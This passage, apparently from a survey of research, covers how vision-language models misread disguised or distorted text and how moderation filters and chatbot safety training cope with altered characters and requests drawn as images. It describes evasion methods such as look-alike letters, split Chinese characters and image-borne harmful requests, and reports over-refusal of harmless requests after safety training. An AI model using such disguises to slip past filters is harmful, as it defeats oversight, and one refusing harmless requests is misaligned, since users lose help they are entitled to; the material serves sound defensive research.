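The models' scores depended heavily on the word, although people noticed no difference in difficulty. The models named "keyboard" in 56% of attempts and "alphabet" in 50%, but never "hardware" or "checksum". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fail on words whose strokes overlap, and that they have no good way to separate overlapping symbols.

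The instructions may explain part of the gap on English words. The prompts told the models to answer with just the word, "no explanation or thinking", while nothing in the paper suggests that people had to hurry. The more detailed English prompt also described the halves as "diagonally fused", although they were printed in two colours in the same place. Models still did better with this prompt than with the basic one, probably because it revealed that the answer was a single eight-letter word. The instructions are less likely to explain the idiom results, because no model got more than 5% even with a prompt that correctly described the image as a four-character idiom with spliced characters.

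### Two phrases in one font

In July 2026, Eric Lu, who is developing the font generator Mixfont, published Decoy Font, a typeface designed to defeat AI models. According to Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, he was worried about bots harvesting content without permission. The font puts two letters in each position, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft shading. In an example from Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026), people see "sleep early", while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 answered "binge shows".

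İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, used the font in a controlled test. They made 300 images, each with two unrelated phrases of the same length, such as "SORRY ROBOT" in outline and "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading. Every image came in two sizes, 512 by 512 pixels and 64 by 64. Ten people typed whatever they could read, and two of them saw each image. The instructions were to put each text on its own line if they saw more than one, and not to guess. They could take as long as they liked and view the screen from any distance.

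Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received the same images. One prompt asked for all the text, and the other explained the two layers and told the model to ignore the outlines, as if the image were blurred. This guided prompt makes the comparison with people fairer, since they also knew that an image might contain more than one text. The table shows the percentage of phrases transcribed exactly, with the range across the six models.

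| Image size | Phrase | People | Models, simple prompt | Models, guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels | Outline | 99.7 | 80.3 to 98.7 | 94.0 to 99.7 |
| 512 pixels | Shading | 96.3 | 0 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 64 pixels | Outline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 pixels | Shading | 98.7 | 93.7 to 100 | 95.0 to 100 |

The small image is a shrunken copy of the large one, so everything in it is also in the large one. The models read the shaded phrase almost perfectly in the small copy, which shows that they can recognise the blurry letters and know the words. Shrinking removed the sharp outlines. The models therefore failed on the large image because they relied on its fine detail, even though it also contained the coarse detail.

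The guided prompt changed the models' responses but did not help them read more of the text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned two phrases for nearly every large image, and the second was almost never right. Sometimes a model picked up a few of the shaded letters and filled in the rest, but mostly it produced an unrelated phrase. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always returned only one phrase, which is a more useful failure because it doesn't mislead anyone about the second.

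The human score for the large images may be slightly too high because the same people saw both sizes, and anyone who saw the small copy first already knew the shaded phrase. This could explain a few points of difference but not a gap of 95 points.

### Text in the coarse structure of a picture

Similar failures occur with images that nobody made for an experiment. Peng, Huang and colleagues collected 1,076 of them, typically profile photos, from a company's content-moderation system for *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (2026). The images contain text that people can read by squinting or stepping back, because the broad pattern of light and dark forms the letters. Six people transcribed them all and scored 98.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct text. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and Claude Opus 5 22.3. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with far fewer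 parameters than most, scored 26.5, perhaps helped by the many Chinese characters in the images.

Shrinking these images to 40 by 40 pixels helped some models and hurt others. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose to 68.6 and Gemini's to 44.9, but Claude's fell to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's to 6.3. Shrinking works well for Decoy Font because it removes the distracting phrase and leaves the other one intact, but a photograph can lose some of its text along with the distracting detail.

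Shrinking an image also reduces the number of patches the model receives, which might help by itself. Peng and colleagues therefore blurred the images without changing the number of patch vectors that reach the language model. With about 400 vectors per image, blurring raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.4 to 39.3. With 64 vectors, a stronger blur raised it from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less. Fine detail is therefore a major cause of the failure, though the number of vectors may contribute too.

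The researchers also tested how much information about the text remains inside the model by training simple classifiers on the output of its vision component, using artificial images with hidden text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting whether an image contained hidden text. They were much worse at identifying the characters, scoring at best 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters. When a classifier used only the parts of the image that contained the strokes, its score for Chinese characters rose to 0.77. Although the letters are fully present in the image, the vision component's output contains only weak information about them, mixed with information about everything else.

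### Repairing what is on the page

A model can also transcribe text incorrectly even when it can make out every letter. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Ancient Greek and Arabic texts, comparing five open vision-language models with two traditional text recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, which have no language model to suggest likely words. The researchers altered the text before rendering the pages, so the correct transcription was the altered text, even where it was nonsense.

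Shuffling whole words raised the vision-language models' character error rate, roughly the share of characters they got wrong, by at most 1.7 percentage points. Shuffling the letters raised it by 10.6 to 42.5 points, compared with 2.5 to 6.1 points for the traditional recognisers. In both languages, every vision-language model's error rate rose more than any recogniser's.

These figures come from the most severe alteration, which mixed letters from different words of a sentence. The models had no recognisable word to restore, so they were probably not "repairing" odd spellings into plausible ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that unfamiliar letter sequences may be harder for these models to read. Their results on scans of real books fit the repair explanation better. When a vision-language model misread a Greek word in these scans, it wrote another real word 27% of the time, compared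 with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. In Arabic, the figures were 45%, 22% and 34%.

To find out how much a wrong word depended on the image, the researchers computed a gain for each token t that a model wrote:

gain(t) = log P(t | image, prompt) − log P(t | prompt)

A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B's median gain was 0.17 when it wrote a wrong word and 1.40 when it only got an accent or similar mark wrong, so its wrong words came largely from its knowledge of Greek. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for wrong marks, so a fluent mistake does not prove that a model ignored the image.

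Models also correct misspellings inconsistently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, describes a Qwen model that corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" as it was. Scrambled words can also cause errors in the unaltered words around them. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those surrounding words was 7.3 times as high as on a clean page. For the traditional recognisers, it was at most 2.7 times as high.

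People also repair text, as when they read "mohter" as "mother". Lee and colleagues compare this habit with the models', and the noisy-channel account would explain both by strong expectations about which words are likely. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a model that read "PEAEC" as "peace" after its developers strengthened its language abilities. On questions about meaningless text, it failed 11 of the 50 items that it or a comparison model might have read, and the comparison model failed 4.

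The evidence for this similarity is limited because neither Lee and colleagues nor Karamolegkou and colleagues asked people to transcribe the altered pages. Someone asked to copy "prbolem" exactly can go letter by letter and would probably make few mistakes.

Understanding a misspelled word and noticing the misspelling are also different skills. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, collected photographs with real spelling mistakes in English and Chinese, such as "quite" for "quiet", and asked models to find and correct them. GPT-4o flagged 48% of the images that contained a mistake and fully corrected 26%. Liang and Zhang report that people did considerably better. A model may miss mistakes because it restores the intended words as it reads, though trouble reading small print would produce the same result.

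### Fonts

Vision-language models can have trouble even with correctly spelled text if the font is unusual. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rendered questions from standard tests as images in four styles: a plain font, inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font. Changing the font moved a model's accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. Handwriting was the only style that lowered accuracy on average.

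The models could still read the handwriting. When Sun and colleagues had two of the models transcribe samples, the models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words wrong. Whether a model transcribed a question correctly also didn't predict whether it answered the question correctly.

The researchers also found that the models wrote much shorter answers to questions in images generally. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when the question was typed and 32 when it was an image, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 31%. With images, it stopped working through the problems step by step. The shorter answers may be why an odd font hurts accuracy when the words are still readable, but the transcription test doesn't establish that.

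This study had no human group. Crowded fonts slow people's reading, so difficult fonts seem mainly to make people slower, whereas they led the models to give more wrong answers. With large type or a standard font, though, the model that *VISTA-Bench* examined was about as accurate on drawn text as on typed text.

### Few readers, unlimited time and hand-picked images

Three studies have a usable human score, with ten, ten and six readers. These groups are too small to show how much people vary, or how children, older people or weak readers would do. They are large enough for the main comparison, because no plausible error in the human scores would bring 96% down to 1%.

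The lack of a time limit is a more serious problem. The students at Durham understood most sentences with swapped letters but read them more slowly. People who scored 96% or 100% on these images may have read them at a glance or taken half a minute over each, and the scores don't show which. They may also have leaned back or squinted, while each model had to answer from a fixed image.

Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a shrunken copy of each image along with the original, which is roughly what a person gains by stepping back. Its score rose from 26.5 to 59.0, closing nearly half of the gap with people. Some of the apparent difference in reading ability therefore comes from how people and models are able to view the images.

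The choice of images limits the conclusions further. Lu designed his font to fool models, Zhang and colleagues looked for distortions that people can read and models can't, and Peng and colleagues were interested in the moderation images because models had missed the text in them. These tests prove that the failures exist, but they don't measure how often models fail on everyday text. None of these researchers looked for images that models read better than people. Models might well do better than people on fully scrambled sentences, which GPT-4 could already restore.

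### Training models on the images they miss

Two methods from 2026 reduce these failures by training a model to work from the original image alone, without the shrunken copy. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, is given an easier version of the image and the correct text, while the model in training is given only the original image. At each step of the answer, training pushes the model's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

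Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in this way on 5,905 examples, more than half of them artificial images with hidden text. Its score on the moderation images rose from 26.5 to 88.6, about ten points below people. Training on correct transcriptions alone raised the score to 72.5 but lowered the model's accuracy on questions about ordinary documents from 95.9% to 64.7%. With the teacher, that accuracy fell only to 93.0%.

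Most of the improvement came from better vision. Updating only the vision part of the model gave a score of 71.1, compared with 29.3 for updating only the language part. Sun and colleagues found the reverse with maths problems in images, where the model could already read the text. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to give the same worked answers to images as to typed questions, and updating only its language part raised its accuracy from 31% to 93%.

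In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the teacher method to a wider range of difficult text. Their teacher had access to a resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed version of each image. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 50,000 artificial examples, then on 70,000 more using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They tested it on questions about 383 real images covering 13 types of difficult text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these types, with the best result among seven other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Kimi-K3.

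| Type of text | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Encoded in symbols | 0.0 | 68.6 | 31.4 |
| Encoded in lines | 2.9 | 54.3 | 14.3 |
| Mirrored | 20.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Low contrast | 45.7 | 42.9 | 74.3 |
| Stylised letters | 30.0 | 26.7 | 70.0 |
| All 13 types | 29.8 | 57.1 | 45.2 |

Training helped most with patterns that a program can easily produce in large numbers, and not at all with low contrast or stylised letters. On another test set, AdvOCR, the trained model's accuracy rose from 12% to 68% on artificial images but only from 30% to 44% on real ones. On the part of a third set, SmuggleBench, that tests whether models can see difficult text, its score rose from 13.3 to 17.1. The model seems to have learned particular disguises more than a general ability to read disguised text. Its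 performance on ordinary text stayed about the same.

Cao and colleagues don't give a human score for their images. They kept only text that two annotators had transcribed the same way, which ensures that careful people can read it but not that most people would. There is therefore no exact human score to compare with the model's 57.1%, but the model still got more than four in ten questions wrong about text that both annotators could read.

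## Tests of safety filters on text with altered characters

Websites use automatic filters to catch abusive posts, and AI companies use them to catch harmful requests to chatbots. Some people alter their spelling to get past these filters. A filter that reads pixels might be harder to evade than one that reads tokens, but how much this can help depends on what the filter protects.

### Protecting readers and protecting chatbots

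A filter on a comment section protects the people who read the comments, and an insult can only hurt someone who can make it out. Ideally, then, the filter should catch an insult that contains a look-alike Cyrillic letter and ignore a string that nobody could decipher. Drawing the comment as an image is a natural way to do this, because the filter then works from the same letter shapes as the reader, and look-alike characters barely change its input. Like any model, it would still have to learn to handle swapped letters.

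A filter in front of a chatbot has to catch harmful requests that the chatbot can decode, whether or not a person could. GPT-4, for example, could restore fully scrambled sentences that most people would read slowly, if at all. A filter that could read only what people can might miss a harmful request written that way. Text that people can read but the chatbot can't is less of a worry, since the chatbot can't act on it.

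For typed requests, this filter should therefore read the same characters as the chatbot and be about as good at decoding them. A picture of the request matches the chatbot's input less closely, because it leaves out invisible characters that the chatbot still receives. For requests in images, the filter needs the image at the same size the chatbot gets. A filter working from a shrunken copy could read a different message than the chatbot does if the image is like those in the Decoy Font tests.

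A filter can also check the chatbot's answer. This avoids much of the problem, because the answer usually comes back in normal spelling.

### Toxic-comment classifiers in 2019 and 2022

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to give classifiers something like human sight. Their program replaced random characters with similar ones, either accented versions of the same letter or a wider range that is harder to read. Six people with native or near-native English then tried to restore altered sentences. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average. With accents only, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, close to the 72.5% they copied perfectly when the sentences were unaltered.

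A classifier for toxic comments did worse. When the program replaced a tenth of the characters, using the harder range, the classifier gave about 24% of the toxic comments a lower toxicity score and only 3% of the harmless comments a higher one. A lower score doesn't always mean that a filter would miss the comment, but the errors favoured abusive writers.

Eger and colleagues tried three defences:

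- They trained the classifier on text with a fifth of its characters replaced.
- They described each character to the classifier by a picture of 24 by 24 pixels instead of a learned vector, an early form of the pixel idea that works one character at a time.
- They normalized the text, replacing every unusual character with the ordinary one whose picture was closest.

Pictures alone helped little on two of the four tasks and slightly hurt results there, but combining pictures with training on altered text always did better than either alone. Normalization almost completely repaired accented text. On the harder alterations, the combined method beat normalization on every task except toxic comments. In one example, a few accents cut a comment's toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11 on a scale up to 6. Normalization brought it back to 3.57, and the combined method to 2.05. So on toxic comments, the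 task closest to a real filter, using pictures to clean up the text worked at least as well as feeding them to the model.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a byte-level model for Perspective, a Google service that rates comments for toxicity. At each position in the text, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes, blends them according to their scores, and then halves the length of the sequence. In this way it learns something like its own tokenizer.

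Researchers tested toxic-comment classifiers by replacing letters in English comments with similar-looking characters, at rates from 10% to 50%, and sometimes deleting vowels. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. On clean text, the byte-level model and the subword models did about equally well. On altered text, the byte-level model did best at every rate, though all the models got worse as the rate rose. One of the subword models had also been trained on billions of online comments, so that training alone can't explain the byte-level model's lead.

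The byte-level model's lead over the subword model mostly disappeared after both had trained on comments with 30% of the letters altered. The byte-level model then scored 86.0, as good as on clean text, and the subword model scored 84.5, about two points below its clean score. Working with bytes therefore helped most against alterations that were not in the training data, which is where a filter most needs help.

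The larger byte-level model scored 97.7 on real English comments sent to the service, below the 98.2 scored by the subword model trained on comments. Real comments presumably contain many typos and some deliberate disguises, but apparently not enough for tolerance of altered spelling to give the byte-level model the higher score.

Google put the larger version into service in December 2021 for ten new languages, where it typically returned a score in about 200 milliseconds. The service still used its existing model for English, so the test on altered English didn't measure what users were getting.

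### When altered words stop being legible

Lees and colleagues did not check whether people could still read comments with half the letters replaced. If people couldn't, a filter for human readers had no need to catch those comments. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), Seth, Stureborg and colleagues collected the judgments needed to tell readable altered text from unreadable text.

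Researchers replaced letters in common English words with similar-looking ones chosen from about 12,000 Unicode characters. Paid online workers saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and said which was easier to read, or whether both or neither was legible. After each round, the researchers made the two versions more alike to make the judgments harder. Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49% of the pairs, and two of the three agreed for another 44%, so legibility depends partly on the reader.

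The amount of alteration did not reliably predict whether a word was legible. A formula that used only the share of letters replaced, and how far down the list of similar characters the replacements came from, was right 68% of the time. Roughly seven in ten of the test words were legible, so always answering "legible" would have done as well. A limit such as "half the letters" is therefore a poor way to judge whether people can read a word.

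Models trained on the judgments did much better. One that took images of the words as input was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the byte-level model ByT5. The gap was wider when the task was to pick the more legible of two versions, where the image-based model scored 85.8% and ByT5 at most 76.9%.

ByT5's result is surprising because bytes carry no information about a letter's appearance. Seth and colleagues suggest that similar-looking characters appeared in the same contexts in its training text. It could also have learned some of these substitutions from the 20,000 fine-tuning examples. Either way, a byte-level model can learn which characters people accept for which letters, though it seems to learn less well how closely they resemble each other.

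Neither model could serve as a filter by itself, because both received the original word along with the altered one, and a filter would have to infer the original. The workers saw each word without a sentence around it, so the data set probably underestimates what people can read in a real comment. It covers only replaced letters, not swaps, deletions or extra spaces.

### Altered Chinese posts, typed and drawn

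The most direct comparison of typed and drawn text in moderation is *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested how 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified short texts from three existing collections of Chinese online posts. Each text was hostile to a social group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too unclear to label without more context. The researchers counted the hostile and abusive texts as harmful.

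The researchers altered Chinese characters in two ways. Many characters consist of parts that are characters themselves, so 加 ("add") can be split into 力口. The researchers also replaced parts with look-alikes from other scripts, such as Japanese katakana. They marked the words that decide each text's label, such as an insult or the name of its target, and altered only these words, only the words around them, or both. Every model judged the original and altered versions under the same instructions, which produced 176,916 pairs of judgments.

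Altering the characters made the models miss a larger share of harmful texts (up 6.1 percentage points) and flag a larger share of non-harmful ones (up 4.7 points). The table shows how the effect depended on which words were altered.

| Altered words | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Surrounding words only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
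| Average | 5.0 | 75.7% |

The models labelled about 50% of the original texts correctly and about 45% of the altered ones, a relative loss of about 10%. They mislabelled about a quarter of the texts they had originally labelled correctly, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but they also correctly labelled some texts they had previously got wrong, which raised it by about 7 points. Some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary inconsistency. Wang and colleagues made the models' answers as repeatable as the services allowed, but they do not report how often a model changes its answer when it sees the same text twice.

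The false alarms are harder to explain. Altering only the surrounding words raised their rate by 4.8 points, nearly as much as altering only the deciding words (5.1). The models may flag a sentence just because the writing is unusual, or they may misread a harmless sentence as an insult. Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd-looking text as evidence of harm, since people also mix scripts and write creatively for innocent reasons.

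People could still read the altered characters. Two annotators who saw single characters without context identified the original 99% of the time. This result is less independent than it appears, because the researchers had already discarded every alteration that they judged by eye to hide the original character. The annotators identified every look-alike from another script, but the reported percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 altered characters they checked were of that kind. Nobody measured how long people took or how well they classified the altered texts.

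### Does drawing the text help?

Ten of the 12 models accept both typed text and images, and each judged the same 157 texts in both forms. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was altered, averaged over these ten models. In some runs, the instructions included a warning that the text might be deliberately disguised.

| Alteration | Warning | Typed text | Image |
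|---|---|---|---|
| Characters split into parts | No | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Characters split into parts | Yes | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| Parts replaced with look-alikes | No | 76.1 | 80.7 |
| Parts replaced with look-alikes | Yes | 77.6 | 81.7 |

Giving the models the text as an image raised their accuracy by four to five percentage points when characters were replaced with look-alikes and lowered it by about as much when characters were split. Averaged over the two alterations, accuracy was the same for typed text and images, at about 79% without the warning and 81% with it. Accuracy on the original texts was about 64% in both forms.

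The pattern fits the prediction that pixels help most where the altered text looks most like the original. A katakana symbol that replaces part of a character looks much like that part, but a tokenizer gives it an unrelated number. Splitting a character changes its appearance more, because its two halves spread out into two full-width characters. A model that reads tokens has still processed those halves many times as ordinary Chinese characters, and it may also have learned from its training text which characters contain them.

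Results varied far more between models than between typed text and images. With look-alike characters throughout the text and no warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 91.5% of its correct decisions on typed text and 94.4% on images. Intern-S1-Pro, an open Chinese model, kept 43.3% and 52.5%. Warning the models about disguised text raised the share kept by only one or two percentage points on average.

With images, the results also varied with the font. Wang and colleagues tried two fonts with two Intern models. In one setting, changing from a plain font to one with serifs cut the share of correct decisions kept from 76.5% to 63.3%, and in another it raised the share from 60.9% to 68.7%. The test covered two models and 157 texts, so the size of the font's effect is uncertain. Still, someone building a pixel filter would have to pick a font, and the best one may not be the font that readers see.

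### Reading errors and judgment errors

Each model had to copy out the text as it appeared, write the message it thought the author intended, and then give a label. This let Wang and colleagues find where each answer first went wrong. On altered texts, 24.8% of answers first went wrong at the copying step, 12.0% at the intended message and 32.8% at the label, while 30.4% were right throughout. These shares depend on how closely a model's copy has to match the text to count as correct. Copying errors range from 17% to 34%, and labelling errors from 27% to 39%.

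Labelling errors were the largest group, and better reading wouldn't remove them. Even if the models read the altered texts perfectly, they would presumably do only as well as on the original texts, half of which they mislabelled. Some of those errors are disagreements about where to draw the line between labels. Before discussing their differences, two human annotators scored only 0.33 for agreement on the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

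Models sometimes label a text correctly even when they misread it. About 45% of the altered texts got the right label, but only about 30% also had the right copy and the right message. So roughly a third of the right labels came with a faulty reading, perhaps because a model can recognise an insult from a few words without working out the whole sentence.

One of the three source collections consists of real posts whose writers had replaced offensive words with similar-sounding ones before the researchers altered anything. Reading pixels can't help with these posts, because every character is correctly formed and the clue is in the pronunciation. Programs or researchers produced all the other alterations in these tests, except those in the comments sent to Perspective. In translation, pixel models had a large lead on simulated errors but almost none on real Reddit comments, so results on simulated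 errors may overstate how useful pixel filters would be.

### Normalizing the text before filtering

Normalization repairs the text without changing the classifier. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built the most detailed recent test of this approach for a Polish safety classifier, a fairly small subword model that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their converter changes Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin letters, closes up spaced-out words, removes repeated letters and turns digits used in place of letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

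The test used 520 Polish prompts, which the researchers altered in six ways. They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags text wrongly.

| Condition | Macro F1 | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 0.496 | – |
| Altered text | 0.405 | 8.7% |
| Altered text after normalization | 0.473 | 3.0% |

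Normalization recovered 6.9 of the roughly 9 points lost to the alterations. With look-alike characters, every decision after normalization matched the one on the clean text. A pixel model gets the same benefit from the image of the text, so one of the strongest arguments for pixel filters is much weaker where a simple conversion table works. Scores after normalization were lowest, at 0.426, on text that combined several kinds of alteration.

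Górski and colleagues call the test a partly closed loop because they were reversing changes they had made themselves. The classifier had also been trained on three of the six alterations. The result shows that the converter works on alterations its designers anticipated, but not how it would do against someone who knows the rules and looks for an alteration they don't cover. A picture-based filter has an advantage here, at least in principle, because nobody has to list the look-alikes in advance.

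The test also gives little information about false alarms, because all 520 prompts were harmful. A converter that turns digits into letters could turn a harmless product code into a word that the classifier flags. Even without a converter, the classifier flagged 85.5% of the posts labelled harmless in another Polish collection at the same settings.

If a safety filter checks normalized text but the chatbot receives the original, the two may interpret the message differently. Sending the normalized text to both avoids this, but the chatbot then can't distinguish, for example, m² from m2.

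### Safety training and requests in images

Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests also acts as a filter. Developers built many vision-language models by adding image input to a language model that had already learned to refuse typed requests. If refusals depended only on what a request means, they would carry over to the same request in a picture. Whether they do matters for systems like SeeTok, which would turn everything the user types into an image.

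*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models and found that they refused harmful requests less often when part of the request was in an image. The drop was largest for medical requests, which the models had refused reliably as typed text. The models also understood less of what they read in images, but refusals fell even among the requests they did understand. The models were older, and none came from the leading companies.

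One explanation is that images and typed text end up in different regions of the model's internal space, and safety training covers only the region where typed text falls. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between the two in five open models. Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71, but with only five models a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

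Their experiment is better evidence than the correlation. When developers connect a vision component to a language model, they first train the connection to produce the right captions for images. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for distance to this stage:

total loss = caption loss + α × average of ‖v − t‖²

Here v is the vector for a piece of the image, t is the vector for a token of its caption, and the average is over all such pairs. The factor α keeps the penalty about as large as the caption loss. Lowering the total pulls the image vectors towards the text vectors, where the existing safety training should apply. The method needs no examples of harmful requests.

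Across seven tests, the penalty reduced the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA, an open vision-language model, from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model underneath it gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the same requests as typed text. On the test that draws the request as text, LLaVA's rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%, compared with 0.5% for the typed version. A second model, ShareGPT4V, improved on that test from 46.9% to 35.1%. So the gap seems to be part of the cause, but narrowing it did not reliably reduce unsafe answers to drawn text.

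Telling a model to refuse also works less well when the request is in an image. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, put a short note before each request, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The note cut unsafe answers from LLaVA-CoT, a version of LLaVA that reasons before answering, from 55.6% to 0% when the requests were typed, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when they were in images. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the typed requests came without any image, which makes LLaVA-CoT skip its visual reasoning.

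Training on harmful requests in images can close most of this gap, but it has a drawback. Yousaf and colleagues compared several training methods on LLaVA-CoT, counting how often the model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones that only look sensitive, such as the word "Shoot!!" with a photo of a basketball game.

| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
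|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| Yousaf and colleagues' method | 1.7% | 55.9% |

Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align train the model to imitate safe reasoning written by a stronger model. Yousaf and colleagues instead have the model write its own examples, guiding it once while it reasons and again when it answers. Their method refuses fewer harmless requests than the others at a similar level of safety, but it still refuses more than half of them, compared with 31% for the untrained model. These requests were designed to be hard cases, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals.

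Showing text as a picture does not seem to trigger refusals by itself. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 vision-language models on describing pictures of written instructions. When the instructions were harmless, 17 models refused less than 2% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the time. When the instructions were harmful, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1, although describing a picture is not the same as following the instructions in it. The best response was to describe the picture and warn about its content without repeating the harmful details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this only 12.9% of the time.

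A model that refuses to describe harmful text cannot moderate it. Explaining the task may be an easy way to prevent such refusals. Wang and colleagues told their models to evaluate the content for moderation and not to refuse, and only 0.1% of the answers on altered texts were unusable.
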